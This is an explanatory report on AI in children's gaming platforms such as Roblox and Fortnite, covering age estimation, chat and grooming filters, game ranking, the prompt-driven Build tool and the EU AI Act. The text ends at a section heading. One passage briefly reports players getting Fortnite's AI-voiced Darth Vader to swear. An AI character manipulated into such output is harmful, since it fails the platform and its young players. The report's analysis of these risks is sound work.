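# Generative AI on children's gaming platforms: is it a low-risk use of AI?

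## The platforms, their young players and where AI is used

Roblox and Fortnite are online gaming platforms where people play, chat and spend money in games that other users have built. Both have very large audiences, and on Roblox most of the players whose ages the company has checked are under 18. Both platforms now use AI in almost everything they do. It generates scenery, code and sometimes whole games, writes dialogue for some characters, filters chat, estimates players' ages, and selects which games each player sees first when they open the app.

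### Games that users make

Roblox opened in 2006. The company behind it makes almost none of the games. It supplies the game engine (the software that draws a 3D world and works out what happens when things in it move or collide), the servers, the accounts and a free editing program, Roblox Studio. Users build games in Studio, such as an obstacle course or a pet shop, and publish them. Anyone whose account allows it can then join from a phone, a computer or a console. *Build Without Limits on Roblox* (Roblox, 2026) states the founding idea: "You make the game." Games, items, images and messages that come from a platform's users rather than its owner are called user-generated content. The term includes both a line that a child types into a chat window and a game that took a team six months to make.

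Every player appears as an avatar, a traditionally blocky figure that the player dresses and keeps from game to game. Clothes and in-game advantages cost Robux, the platform's virtual currency, which users buy with real money. Covering Companies' *Roblox wants to grow up* (2025) describes a young player who gets Robux about once a year, as a birthday present or after making her father a slideshow to justify the purchase. Part of the money goes to the people who make the games, and some of them make a living from it. According to Game World Observer, the 1,000 most successful developers received an average of $1.1 million each in the year to autumn 2025.

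Fortnite began as Epic Games' own game and has since become partly a platform like Roblox. It is best known for its "battle royale", in which up to 100 players fight until one player or team is left. In March 2023, Epic released an editor that lets users build "islands", their own games inside Fortnite, according to App2Top's *The total payments to island creators in Fortnite have exceeded one billion* (2026). There were more than 260,000 islands by September 2025. Developers receive 40% of island revenue, according to Tubefilter (2026). By May 2026, players were spending 47% of their hours on these islands, according to GamesBeat's *Epic Games has paid out $1 billion to creators* (2026).

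Minecraft, which Microsoft owns, is a building game that people buy once and play alone or together on servers. Independent operators run many of those servers under their own rules, so no single company oversees all the chat. In China, NetEase's *Eggy Party*, a cartoonish party game popular with schoolchildren, also lets players build and share levels. National rules in force since 2021 allow under-18s to play online for only one hour a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

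### How many players, and how old

Roblox averaged 138 million daily active users (accounts that someone logs into on a given day) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Takahashi (2026) in *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls*. Roblox's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) gives a figure of 151.5 million for a year earlier, when a few games were drawing very large numbers of players. The figure fell to 132 million in early 2026 and 123 million in the second quarter, then partly recovered.

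Fortnite has more than 75 million monthly users, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Unreal Engine for Fortnite creator payouts surpass $1bn* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with Roblox's daily count because it includes anyone who used Fortnite at least once in the month. *Fortnite's Out of Time Event Drew More Than 19 Million Players* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that more than 19 million people were online at once for a live event with a Drake concert.

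Ages are harder to establish. Until the end of 2025 Roblox's figures rested on whatever birthday a user had typed in. In January 2026 the company began to require an age check, usually an estimate from a picture of the face, from anyone in the world who wanted to chat, and it switched its statistics to the checked ages. The best recent breakdown comes from Roblox (2026), in its shareholder letter for the second quarter, and covers the last week of June:

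| Age group | Share of age-checked daily users |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 35% |
| 13 to 17 | 38% |
| 18 and over | 27% |

In total, 73% of the checked users were under 18, but only 57% of daily users had gone through an age check by then. With 123 million daily users, that means about 25 million checked children under 13 and 27 million checked teenagers on an average day. If the unchecked users have the same mix of ages, about 90 million daily users are minors.

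Roblox warns that users who have not had their age checked may have a different age mix from those who have. There is some reason to think the split among checked users is about right, since it has barely changed as more people were checked. Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gave identical percentages at the end of January, when 45% of users had been checked. However, the second-quarter letter reports that 60% of under-18s have been checked, against 57% of all users, which would mean that minors are slightly overrepresented and that their true share is nearer 70%. That correction depends on knowing the ages of unchecked users. If Roblox takes those from typed-in birthdays, some children will be counted as adults, and the true share of minors would be higher than the corrected figure. Around seven in ten seems a fair estimate of the share of users who are under 18.

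The earlier, self-reported figures made the audience look older, as Roblox wrote it had expected. The share of under-13s hardly changed, though. Game World Observer reported that 67% of daily users were over 13 in the third quarter of 2025, which leaves about a third under 13, close to the checked figure of 35%. If the two figures are at all comparable, most of the misstatement probably came from teenagers passing as adults.

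By the end of September 2026, the share of Roblox users whose age had been checked had risen to 64% worldwide and 75% in the United States, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). That left about 50 million people a day playing without an age check. The same article cites Roblox's estimate that about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use the platform every day.

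Users spent 29 billion hours on Roblox in the second quarter of 2026, or a little over two and a half hours per active user per day. In August, two US senators, Hawley and Durbin (2026), asked the company for daily hours and the share of accounts under active parental oversight, both broken down by single year of age from five upwards.

### An evening on Roblox

Take an invented ten-year-old, Nora, who has an hour and a half before bed.

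When a player wants to chat on Roblox, an AI model estimates their age from their face, using the phone's camera. The estimate determines whether they can chat and with whom, and it can still apply months later. Age also determines the type of account. Since June 2026 Roblox has had two types for younger users, Kids and Select, which give access to about 30,000 of the platform's millions of games. In its response to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Roblox says it also looks at behaviour. If an account registered to a young child shows the playing habits of a teenager or an adult, the user may have to take another age check.

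Her home screen shows a row of games under the heading "Recommended For You", ordered by a ranking system. Roblox says the system now uses 28 days of player behaviour, up from seven. The data include how often people who see a game's icon press Play, how many first-time players leave almost at once (typically within 30 to 90 seconds), on how many days people spend money, and how many Robux they spend. The order visibly affects what children do. In spring 2026 the company changed the system to favour games that keep players coming back over games that sell a lot quickly. Spending per hour then fell, most of all among younger players in the United States and Canada, and Roblox attributed part of the fall to the change.

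Nora picks a game about running an animal hospital. AI very likely helped to make it. Roblox says that in October 2026, more than 80% of its top 100 games by hours played used AI (Takahashi, 2026). That can mean anything from a developer asking an assistant to fix some code to a game made almost entirely from prompts. One game made almost entirely from prompts had reached the top ten by number of simultaneous players by the end of September. If Nora lives in a country with early access, she can use Roblox's Build tool to make a basic game by typing a description. Games made with Build go first to players aged 16 and over, and need a longer review before they reach an account like hers.

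The receptionist at the hospital's front desk is an AI character. In most games, a developer has written every line such a character can say. Here a language model generates the replies on the spot, so Nora can ask about a sick hamster or her homework and get an answer.

She types a message to the other children in the waiting room. A filter checks it before it appears on their screens and may block it. If she spoke instead, speech recognition could turn her words into text, a feature Roblox calls Voice Typing. Moderation software also monitors voice chat. Because a single message can look innocent, another detector searches conversations over a longer period for the pattern of grooming, in which someone builds trust with a child in order to exploit the child sexually.

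Then she visits the hospital's shop, where a golden stethoscope costs some Robux. The price or the placement of the button may be part of an experiment that shows half the players one version and half another. Developers have run such experiments for years. In July 2026 Roblox announced an AI agent for game makers that will suggest which tests to run to raise engagement, retention and revenue.

She leaves the game at half past eight. The home screen shows a new row of suggestions, and her activity this evening is now a small part of the data used to choose tomorrow's.

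### Making, policing and ranking

The systems Nora encounters during her evening are all called AI, but they do quite different jobs. The receptionist and the generated parts of the hospital come from generative models, which are AI models that produce new text, speech, images, 3D objects or code from a prompt. During training, a generative model goes through an enormous number of examples and adjusts its internal numbers until it is good at predicting them. A language model usually learns to predict the next fragment of text. To write a reply, it predicts one fragment, adds it to the conversation and predicts the next, until the reply is complete. The choice of each fragment usually involves some chance, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. Nobody can list everything such a model might produce. Models for images and 3D objects work differently, but the same is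 true of them. Roblox told its shareholders that creators on its platform were generating more than 60,000 3D objects a day by mid-2026.

The chat filter, by contrast, is a classifier, a model that sorts an input into categories people have fixed in advance, such as allowed and not allowed. It normally produces a score. Suppose a filter gives the message "what school do you go to" a score of 0.7 for asking for personal information. Whether Nora's friends see the message depends on the threshold the company has chosen. The filter blocks the message if the threshold is 0.6 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.8. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones. An age estimation model first produces a number of years, but the platform converts that number into an age band and acts on the band, so in practice it also sorts people into categories.

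The ranking system predicts how a particular player will respond to each available game and orders the games accordingly. It does not write or forbid anything, but for a new game its ranking can matter as much as approval. Roblox cites the rule "If no one plays it—no one can find it" to explain why it does not expect poor AI-made games to flood its home page.

| AI function | What goes in | What comes out | Its job |
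|---|---|---|---|
| Game and object generation | A creator's description or image | Code, objects, scenes, whole games | Producing content |
| AI characters | A player's words, plus the developer's instructions | Live dialogue | Producing content |
| Content checks | Games, items and images that users upload | Approval, refusal or referral | Policing |
| Chat filtering | A typed or spoken message | Delivery or a block | Policing |
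| Grooming detection | Conversations over time | A warning for further review | Policing |
| Age estimation | A face, later also playing habits | An age band | Policing |
| Recommendation | Records of play and spending | An ordered list of games | Ranking |
| Agents for game makers | Data on how players behave | Suggested tests and changes | Advising developers |

The division is based on what the AI does, not on the underlying technology. The same large language model that could write the receptionist's lines can also serve as a classifier, if developers give it a written policy and a chat message and ask whether the policy permits the message. The jobs also depend on one another. A game made with Build has to pass safety checks before anyone else can play it, and an AI character's replies need some kind of filter, just as a child's messages do, so each new generative tool gives the policing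 systems more to check.

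## What it means to call an AI deployment low-stakes

When the European Commission explains the EU's AI Act to the public, it gives AI-enabled video games and spam filters as examples of "minimal or no risk" AI. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI into four levels of risk. It bans some practices outright. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will have to meet strict requirements. Providers of chatbots and content generators have to disclose that AI is involved. Everything else falls into the minimal-risk level, for which the Act adds no rules.

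*Artificial intelligence act*, a page from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, states that AI-powered games "can be used freely" and that the Act does not affect them. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists computer games among the uses that present no particular risk, but adds that minimal rules, such as transparency duties, may still apply.

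### Christiano's definition

AI researchers have a stricter idea of what makes a setting safe. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), called a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A bad decision does little harm, and the developers learn from it and change the system before anything irreversible happens.

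He also gave a mathematical version. Suppose a system makes T decisions, one after another. Let ρ (rho) be the most that any one decision can cost, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from a given one. Christiano's goal is that the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people want, should stay within some constant multiple of

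ρ × k × √T

The limit on the total loss grows with the square root of T, so the limit per decision falls as T increases. If we ignore the constant and set ρ = 1 and k = 100, the limit after a million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is a million, or 0.01 per decision, because the early mistakes are averaged over a long run of good behaviour. But if a single decision can cause a loss of a million instead of 1, the limit after 100 million decisions is 10,000 per decision, which is too high to be reassuring. Christiano noted that the formula is only meaningful when ρ × k, the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake.

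Christiano assumed low stakes to isolate a research problem, rather than to describe games or any other product. An AI system can go wrong because its developers trained it towards a bad goal, or it can have a good goal and still do something disastrous in a situation unlike its training. Assuming low stakes let him set the second problem aside for a while and work on the first. He did not think the assumption made a setting harmless. Even where every single decision is minor, he wrote, things can deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people do not understand.

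His definition is still useful for games because it shows how strict the label is. It covers *any* small number of decisions, so a system that usually behaves very well does not meet it if a few of its mistakes are terrible.

### Five premises

The everyday belief about games is looser than Christiano's definition. It seems to rest on five premises, and each of them can be true of one AI system and false of another:

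1. **Each error does little harm.** The test is the worst errors the system makes, since the typical ones are almost certain to pass.
2. **The platform can undo the harm.** It can restore a wrongly deleted game or refund some Robux. It cannot take back a photograph that a child has sent to a stranger.
3. **Someone notices errors and fixes them quickly.** The clock starts at the first error, which may be long before the first complaint.
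4. **The people affected can protect themselves.** They have to recognise that something is wrong and know how to block, report or leave. Many adults can do this. A seven-year-old often cannot.
5. **Harm stays inside the game.** This fails when a family's money, a child's address or a conversation leaves it.

Christiano's definition of low stakes requires that any harm be small, reversible and quickly corrected. People who call something "just a game" often rely on two other assumptions, that users can protect themselves and that harm stays contained, but neither is part of the definition.

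In Nora's animal hospital, a generative model might put a bed in the ward that floats half a metre above the floor. All five premises hold, and somebody will probably find it funny. The chat filter might also let through a message asking for Nora's username on another app. This looks like an even smaller error than the bed, since the message is a single friendly line that would be hard for most filters to catch. But it may begin an off-platform move, in which someone shifts a conversation to another app where Roblox can no longer see it. If the sender is dangerous, the harm then happens outside the game, the company may never hear of it, and retraining the filter the next week is too late to help Nora.

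### The case for the everyday view

There is a good case for treating games as low-stakes, because the great majority of AI errors in them are trivial. If one of the tens of thousands of 3D objects that Roblox creators generate each day comes out misshapen, the creator deletes it and tries again. If a filter blocks a harmless word, the player types another. Nobody loses a job or a mortgage, or gets the wrong diagnosis, which are the kinds of harm that the Act's high-risk level mostly addresses.

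Players also know that a game is fiction, so a dragon generated by a model deceives them no more than one drawn by an artist. According to the legal publication Conventus Law, a May 2026 draft of the Commission's transparency guidelines exempted images and sound generated as part of gameplay because the player plainly understands that the environment is fictional.

Correction can also be very fast. These systems run on a company's servers, so the company can change or switch off a feature for everyone within minutes, which no maker of cars or dolls can do. In 2025, Epic Games quickly corrected an AI-voiced Darth Vader in Fortnite after players got him to swear. A large audience helps because faults appear sooner. If a fault affects one player in ten million each day, it will take almost three years, on average, to appear in a game with 10,000 daily players. On a platform with more than 100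 million, it will appear on the first day.

This case is convincing for generated scenery, objects and most game dialogue, but much weaker for the systems that moderate a platform. A message from a stranger is real, even inside a fictional game. A company that switches off a faulty chat filter must either leave chat unfiltered or shut it down. A large audience speeds up the discovery of errors only if someone recognises them as errors. When a grooming detector misses a case, the conversation looks like any other in the records until a child or a parent reports it.

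### What scale does to a rare harm

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity (Ebers, 2024, *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm to one person. Multiplying that by the number of people exposed gives the expected total harm.

Suppose that on any given day an AI system's mistakes lead to severe harm for one user in ten million. The rate is invented and is not an estimate for any real platform. For a single child on a single day, the risk is so small that a parent could reasonably ignore it. In early 2026, though, Roblox averaged 132 million daily users:

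132,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 13.2 cases a day

13.2 × 365 ≈ 4,800 cases a year

The risk also builds up for each child. A child who plays every day for five years faces it 1,825 times, for a total risk of about 1 in 5,500.

An average error rate would show almost none of this. Suppose the platform's AI makes 100 decisions per user per day (what to show, what to block, how to answer) and gets 99.9% of them right. It would then make 13.2 billion decisions and 13.2 million errors a day, 13 of them severe. The table compares this starting point with two changes, one that appears to be an improvement and one that does not change the accuracy figure.

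| Situation | Errors a day | Severe cases a day | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.2 million | 13 | 99.9% |
| Engineers halve the trivial errors | 6.6 million | 13 | 99.95% |
| Severe cases double | 13.2 million | 26 | 99.9% |

Random checks would do little to find severe cases. If there were one severe case per billion decisions, an auditor who examined a million random decisions would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding any. Severe cases have to be looked for specifically, through user reports, police referrals or tests designed to provoke them.

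How much the 13 cases should count against the millions of trivial errors depends on their severity. If a severe case is more than a million times as bad as a wrongly blocked "hello", the 13 cases outweigh all the trivial errors combined. The sexual exploitation of a child seems to pass that threshold easily. Some people would refuse to make this calculation. Ebers argues that focusing on risk to society as a whole can lead regulators to dismiss even immense harms to individuals, and that violations of fundamental rights are hard to rank on a single scale of severity.

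The count of thirteen cases a day doesn't show whether AI does better than the alternatives. With a simple list of forbidden words instead, the platform might have far more cases, and AI would then be the right choice. A detector that stops nine dangerous conversations in ten is well worth having, but it is still a high-stakes system because it misses one in ten.

### What the AI Act requires of games

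The Council's claim that the Act does not affect AI-powered games is too strong. In its guidelines, the Commission places particular uses of AI in games at every one of the higher levels:

| Level | Example from games | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Personalised, unpredictable rewards that drive children to play compulsively | Ban in force since February 2025 |
| High-risk | Reading players' emotions from their faces and posture | Draft guidance; requirements start in December 2027 |
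| Transparency duties | AI characters in multiplayer games | In force since August 2026 |
| Minimal or no risk | Most other AI in games | No rules under the Act |

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, interpret the ban with examples that include a game that analyses children's behaviour with AI and creates "personalised and unpredictable rewards through addictive reinforcement schedules". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

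The ban, however, applies only if the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that AI games and toys which generally bring benefits are unaffected unless they meet all the criteria. It also lists companionship systems built to increase engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they do not manipulate or deceive. A platform's ranking system or price experiments could fall anywhere in the wide gap between ordinary tuning for engagement and the compulsive rewards in the example.

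The transparency duties in Article 50 require providers of AI systems that talk with people to make sure those people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Under the May 2026 draft of the European Commission's guidelines, AI characters in video games could generally count as obvious, according to the law firm Covington. The final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this to single-player games in which no other human could be taking part, and the AI must be obvious to vulnerable players too. Roblox and Fortnite are mostly multiplayer, so the receptionist in Nora's hospital would need a disclosure. The change makes sense because a child in a room full of avatars can't easily tell which ones are controlled by people.

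The duty also depends partly on who actually plays the game, as a lawyer who advises games companies points out in Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules*. If children may be playing, the European Commission expects a notice they can understand and thinks periodic reminders will probably be necessary. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

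Providers of generative models must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video. This duty covers only part of what AI generates for games, because the guidelines exempt source code and 3D meshes (the wire-frame shapes of objects), which make up much of what a tool like Roblox's Build produces. Content that a game generates live and does not store can also go unmarked if marking is technically unfeasible and players know that AI made it. Separately, a company that estimates age from faces must tell everyone it scans, including children, that such a system is in operation.

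The Commission says all these duties start on 2 August 2026, while Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements* gives 2 December for marking. Both dates have passed.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems in May 2026. They are non-binding, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). One example in the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) directly concerns games. It describes a system that tracks players' posture, expressions and gaze to measure their excitement or frustration and improve the game. The guidelines classify this system as high-risk because it recognises emotions from biometric data.

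Several systems that matter more to children's safety fall outside the high-risk category. Age estimation is not high-risk under the draft, because age is not a sensitive characteristic in EU data protection law. Moderation of text and pictures is not high-risk either, because it does not categorise people by their biometric data. Language-based AI companions are not specifically high-risk, though one that read emotions from a user's voice or video could be. The classification depends on the type of data a system uses and what it infers, and very little on what happens when the system is wrong. A camera tool for making a game more fun would therefore have to meet the strict requirements, but an age estimator would not, even if it placed an adult among ten-year-olds.

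Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, makes a wider criticism of the Act that fits this case well. He supports regulating AI by risk but argues that important parts of the Act do not really do so. He says the Act relies on a closed list of high-risk uses, drawn up with little empirical evidence, instead of assessing each system, and does not weigh benefits against risks. It also sharply separates the systems on the list from all others, which it leaves largely unregulated apart from the transparency duties. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the paper, and the paper's complaints about over-regulation suit the industry, but this last criticism goes against the industry's interests because it implies that some systems face too few rules.

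By the same reasoning, "minimal risk" is a default category, so the label doesn't mean that anyone tested games and judged them safe. The Act requires a risk-management system only for AI classified as high-risk. If a company's chat filter or age estimator is not on the Act's high-risk list, the Act does not require the company to find out how often the tool fails, although other laws may.

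## How a text prompt becomes a game

Build, a tab in the Roblox phone app that the company announced in July 2026, generates an entire game, including its scenery. The scenery is the easiest part to call low-stakes, since a misshapen tree hurts nobody. Before Build, someone with an idea for a game had to learn Roblox Studio on a computer and write scripts, or find a partner who could. Roblox began testing Build in New Zealand on 28 July with age-checked users aged nine and over, and now offers it in a limited number of markets.

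### One prompt, step by step

Roblox's example prompt asks for a "cozy adventure game set in a dense forest" with obstacles. Suppose Nora, the ten-year-old from the animal hospital, lives in Auckland and types this prompt.

Her sentence leaves out most details, including how large the forest is, what the obstacles are, what happens to a player who falls in the river, and whether anyone can win. The AI assistant in Roblox Studio, which shares its models and back end with Build, deals with such gaps by planning first. According to Particle.news' *Roblox Overhauls Assistant With Agentic Tools to Plan, Build and Test Games*, the assistant reads the code and objects already in the project, asks clarifying questions and writes a plan that the creator can edit. It starts building once the creator approves the plan, and a ten-year-old will probably approve most of what she is offered.

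A language model then writes the code, a set of instructions for the game engine. For a rotten log across the river, the code might wait one second after an avatar touches the log, then tip the log over and return the avatar to the last checkpoint. Because several people play at once, the model also has to specify where each script runs. Roblox's servers should keep count of the acorns each player has collected, and the player's phone should only display the number. If the model puts the count on the phone, a player can cheat by changing it.

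Roblox (2025) published OpenGameEval, an open-source set of tests for AI assistants in Studio, because ordinary coding tests miss this sort of problem. Its tasks require an assistant to find its way through nested 3D objects (planks inside a bridge inside a forest), divide work between the server and the players' devices, and change a world that keeps the effects of earlier changes. The tasks test only whether a game works, so an assistant could score very well with a game that is unsuitable for ten-year-olds.

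Other models supply the trees, the river, the characters and the sound, and Nora can then walk into her forest. The log tips too early, so she types a request to slow it down. Build changes the existing game, and she tries again. The creator decides how long to continue. Vlad Loktev, Roblox's chief creator officer, told the Axios reporter Bradley Olson that he was "over a thousand prompts deep" into a game of his own.

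Roblox is also automating part of the testing. In April 2026 it gave Studio's assistant the ability to run a game, look for faults, rewrite the code and run the game again, which The Next Web's *Roblox gives its AI assistant the ability to plan, build, and test* calls "self-correcting loops". A testing agent of this kind treats any gap between the plan and the game as a fault, so it should catch a river with no bottom. A signpost with the name of Nora's school on it would not count as a fault if Nora had asked for one.

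When she is satisfied, Nora can share the game with friends or press the publish button. If the game passes Roblox's safety checks, players aged 16 and over around the world can play it.

### Rocks, staircases and cars that drive

Roblox trained a model called Cube to make 3D objects from text. Cube represents a shape as a sequence of short codes and, rather like a language model, predicts the sequence one code at a time from the prompt. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into a mesh.

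A rock needs little more than the mesh, just colours and a solid boundary so that avatars don't walk through it. A car made the same way would look right but wouldn't drive, because its wheels would be bumps on a single lump. To drive, it needs a separate body and wheels, axles that let the wheels turn, a seat, and a script that connects the player's controls to the motor. Roblox supplies this structure with templates. The template for a car lists a body and four wheels, the model generates a shape for each part, and the system attaches that part's behaviour. The company calls this 4D generation, with interaction as the fourth dimension. According to Roblox, Cube's output now ranges from simple props to vehicles that drive and weapons that shoot.

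A related tool, Procedural Models, generates a recipe for an object instead of a fixed surface. If Nora wants twenty steps instead of ten in her treehouse staircase, she changes one number and the tool rebuilds the staircase. In July, Roblox also announced a model that will build an entire scene from one prompt, and described the scenes as editable and playable. If they are, a creator will be able to move or delete individual trees in a generated forest, which is impossible with a generated picture or video.

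Developers can also put generation inside a game and let the players do the prompting. In *Wish Master*, a Roblox game, players have made about 160,000 items this way. Nora's forest is checked after it is made but before strangers see it. An object that a player requests appears in a running game with other people present, so any check has to happen in the seconds between the request and the object's appearance, and the developer has never seen most of what is in the game.

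### "Used AI" and "made by AI"

By late November 2026, more than 500,000 people had tried Build, and they had published more than 70,000 games, according to *A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games* (Olson, 2026). That is an average of about 600 games a day since the test began. About one in seven users published a game, or fewer if some published several. The platform held more than 40 million games, according to *Speculators Inside the Slop Factory* (Nielsen and Chia, 2026), so those made with Build come to less than 0.2% of that total, though most of the world can't use Build yet.

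A more widely quoted figure is that over 80% of Roblox's top 100 games in October used AI. In the company's wording, quoted by Takahashi, these games used AI "to accelerate game creation". Olson writes that they "were built with AI tools", which sounds like heavier use. Roblox has not said how many of the 80-odd games had only light help from AI and how many came mostly from prompts. Its third-quarter report gives one example of a game made almost entirely with AI, the September hit that reached the top ten. That game shows that a mostly generated game can draw a huge audience, but it doesn't show that this is common.

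Professional developers are clearly using AI more, whether or not they rely on it heavily. Takahashi reports that the time top creators spend in AI tools has tripled since the second quarter. Daily use of Roblox's MCP server, which lets outside assistants such as Claude or Cursor work directly in Studio, has risen nearly fivefold. These numbers come from Roblox, which presented them to shareholders as good news. They also describe the platform's most successful developers, who may work very differently from a child on a phone.

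### The dispute over low-quality games

Many players and developers expect Build to flood Roblox with "AI slop", mass-produced content made with almost no effort. Something similar happened on Apple's App Store, where AI coding tools drove an 84% jump in submissions and Apple responded by cracking down on low-quality AI-built apps, according to The Next Web's *Roblox launches Build*.

In GamesBeat's *Roblox Build enables creators to build one-shot mobile games with AI*, a Roblox spokesperson responded to the worry that slop will take over the home page by pointing to the ranking system's preference for retention. Build's games are ranked alongside all the others, so a bad one ranks low. This is a fair answer, since a game that nobody opens does players no harm. Some recent evidence supports it. In November 2026, developers across Roblox published imitations of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, the year's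 biggest release, and Feld (2026) reports in *Why Roblox's GTA VI copy-cats might not be taking off* that they were not catching on.

Retention is a poor measure of originality, however. Olson's son Soren, who is 18 and has played Roblox since he was seven, complains that "the same type of game" becomes popular over and over. A ranking based on retention will not prevent that if players keep returning to the copies. It also doesn't measure whether a game is good for the children who return to it, and it can't rank a bad new game low until some people have played it and not come back.

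Copied games were common on Roblox well before Build. Daniel Nielsen and Aleena Chia interviewed 17 Roblox creators aged 13 to 24 between November 2024 and January 2025, a year and a half before the company announced the tool. All 17 brought up copied games or stolen work. A programmer described buying two supposedly different sets of assets (ready-made scripts, models or sounds) and finding nearly the same code in both. A business manager said that Roblox would probably act against a copy of *Adopt Me*, one of its biggest games, but that medium-sized developers had little protection.

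Almost all of the creators had started making things because they wanted Robux to spend on their own play. One, whose parents had refused to buy any, searched YouTube for ways to earn Robux and found a guide to making avatar clothing. At the rates in the study, if a player paid $5 for 500 Robux and spent them all in one game, the developer received 350 Robux, worth at most $1.35 in cash. Few games earned much, and many creators preferred a fixed payment to a share of the income because they expected the game to fail. Nielsen and Chia argue that these conditions push young developers towards fast, derivative work built from existing assets, which players call shovelware.

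The researchers found their interviewees on Discord servers where people look for paid Roblox work, and only 17 of the 97 they contacted agreed to talk. The sample therefore leans towards people who make games for money, and it can't be used to estimate what share of Roblox games are copies. The paper also mentions shovelware on the PlayStation and Nintendo stores, which don't use Robux, so Roblox's fees are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The interviews do show that people had a motive to churn out games before they had the AI to do it with.

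Build lowers the cost of each attempt at a hit game. Suppose a developer values her time at $10 an hour and a hit would earn her $20,000. A game that takes 200 hours is worth making only if it has at least a one in ten chance of becoming a hit. If AI cuts the work to two hours, a one in a thousand chance is enough, so she can reasonably publish many games that she expects to fail.

### What generation changes for safety

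A ranking system can hide a hundred thousand dull games, but a person or an automated system must still check each one. If 1% of Roblox's 138 million daily users published one game a month, the platform would receive about 46,000 new games a day. When GamesBeat asked how many games one person may create with Build, Roblox gave no number.

Build also removes the need for skill, which used to stop some people from making harmful games, though probably fewer than one might think. Someone who wanted to stage a massacre or a sex scene on Roblox could already copy or buy most of the parts. Build may help Roblox prevent such games, because the request passes through the company's own systems. Roblox can refuse a prompt before any game exists, and a refused prompt is fairly good evidence of what the user wanted. It loses this advantage when a developer uses another company's assistant through the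 MCP server, because it then receives the code and objects but not necessarily the conversation that led to them.

Children have always made Roblox games, but those who published something playable had usually spent months learning how. A nine-year-old can now do it in an afternoon, and may put her name, her school or a drawing of her street into the game without understanding why that matters. The age rule for Build protects young players from unreviewed games, but it also means that until her game passes the longer review, the only strangers who can visit it are 16 or older.

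The hardest change to deal with is that a game's behaviour appears only when the game runs. Unlike a picture, which is the same every time someone looks at it, a game can behave differently after ten minutes, with six players, or when a random number comes up. No general method can work out from a program's code everything it will do. This was also true of hand-written games, but a human programmer usually knew what each script was for. Nora has never read her game's scripts and could not explain them to a reviewer.

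Suppose Build adds a noticeboard to the forest so that visitors can leave messages. Roblox requires developers to send such text through its chat filter, but the generated script omits that step. Nora tests the board by writing "hi", and it works. The testing agent also finds no fault, because messages appear as planned. The omission does no harm until a visitor writes something the filter would have blocked.

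## How games are checked and rated before children play them

Nora taps Publish on her finished forest game, which includes the unfiltered noticeboard. According to *Create games with Build*, Roblox's guide for new creators, the game will go live on her profile after "a quick safety check", with "no approval process, no waiting." It needs further checks before strangers under 16 can play it. Most of these apply to every new game on Roblox, whether a person or an AI model made it.

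### Scans, reviewers and labels

According to Roblox's 2025 transparency report for the EU, AI tools scan a game for problematic language, forbidden content and attempts to get round the safety systems whenever a creator publishes or updates it. Such scans usually check each kind of material separately. One classifier sorts images, another sorts the text on signs and in dialogue, and speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. A scan of the code can look for scripts that skip the chat filter or fetch new content after approval.

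That last kind of scan should catch Nora's noticeboard. Outsiders can't tell how reliably it would, because Roblox removed technical information about its moderation from the public version of its reply to Ofcom, saying bad actors could use it.

Human reviewers check what automated tools flag, what players report, samples for quality control and cases that need judgement. They can't check much else, because Roblox processes billions of uploads a day, according to its *New Publishing Requirements & Evaluation Process for Games* (2026), and had about 3,000 moderators in 2024. Even one billion uploads a day would be more than 300,000 per moderator, so for most content the automated decision is the only one.

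The maturity label, which decides which age groups may open a game, normally comes from the creator, who answers a questionnaire about things like violence, blood and frightening scenes. Roblox currently applies the labels as follows:

| Account type | Ages | Labels it can open |
|---|---|---|
| Kids | 5 to 8 | Minimal, Mild |
| Select | 9 to 15 | Minimal, Mild, Moderate |
| Standard | 16 and over | All except Restricted, which is for adults |

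A creator who declares that a game has no age-restricted content can skip the remaining questions. The game then gets the label "Content May Vary" and is open only to players aged 16 and over.

Creators can lie on the questionnaire, and even honest answers describe the game as built, which may be quite different from what players do in it. Build games skip the questionnaire and automatically get a Moderate label, according to Roblox's *Creating with Build*. Parents therefore can't use the label to distinguish a Build game about feeding ducks from one about a haunted hospital.

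The automatic label keeps every Build game out of Kids accounts, but it depends on the tool used, not on whether AI made the game. If Nora edits her forest in Roblox Studio, it becomes an ordinary game and she has to fill in the questionnaire. If the game then gets a Mild label and passes the same evaluation as any other game, it would seem to be eligible for five-year-olds.

### Why a game is harder to check than a picture

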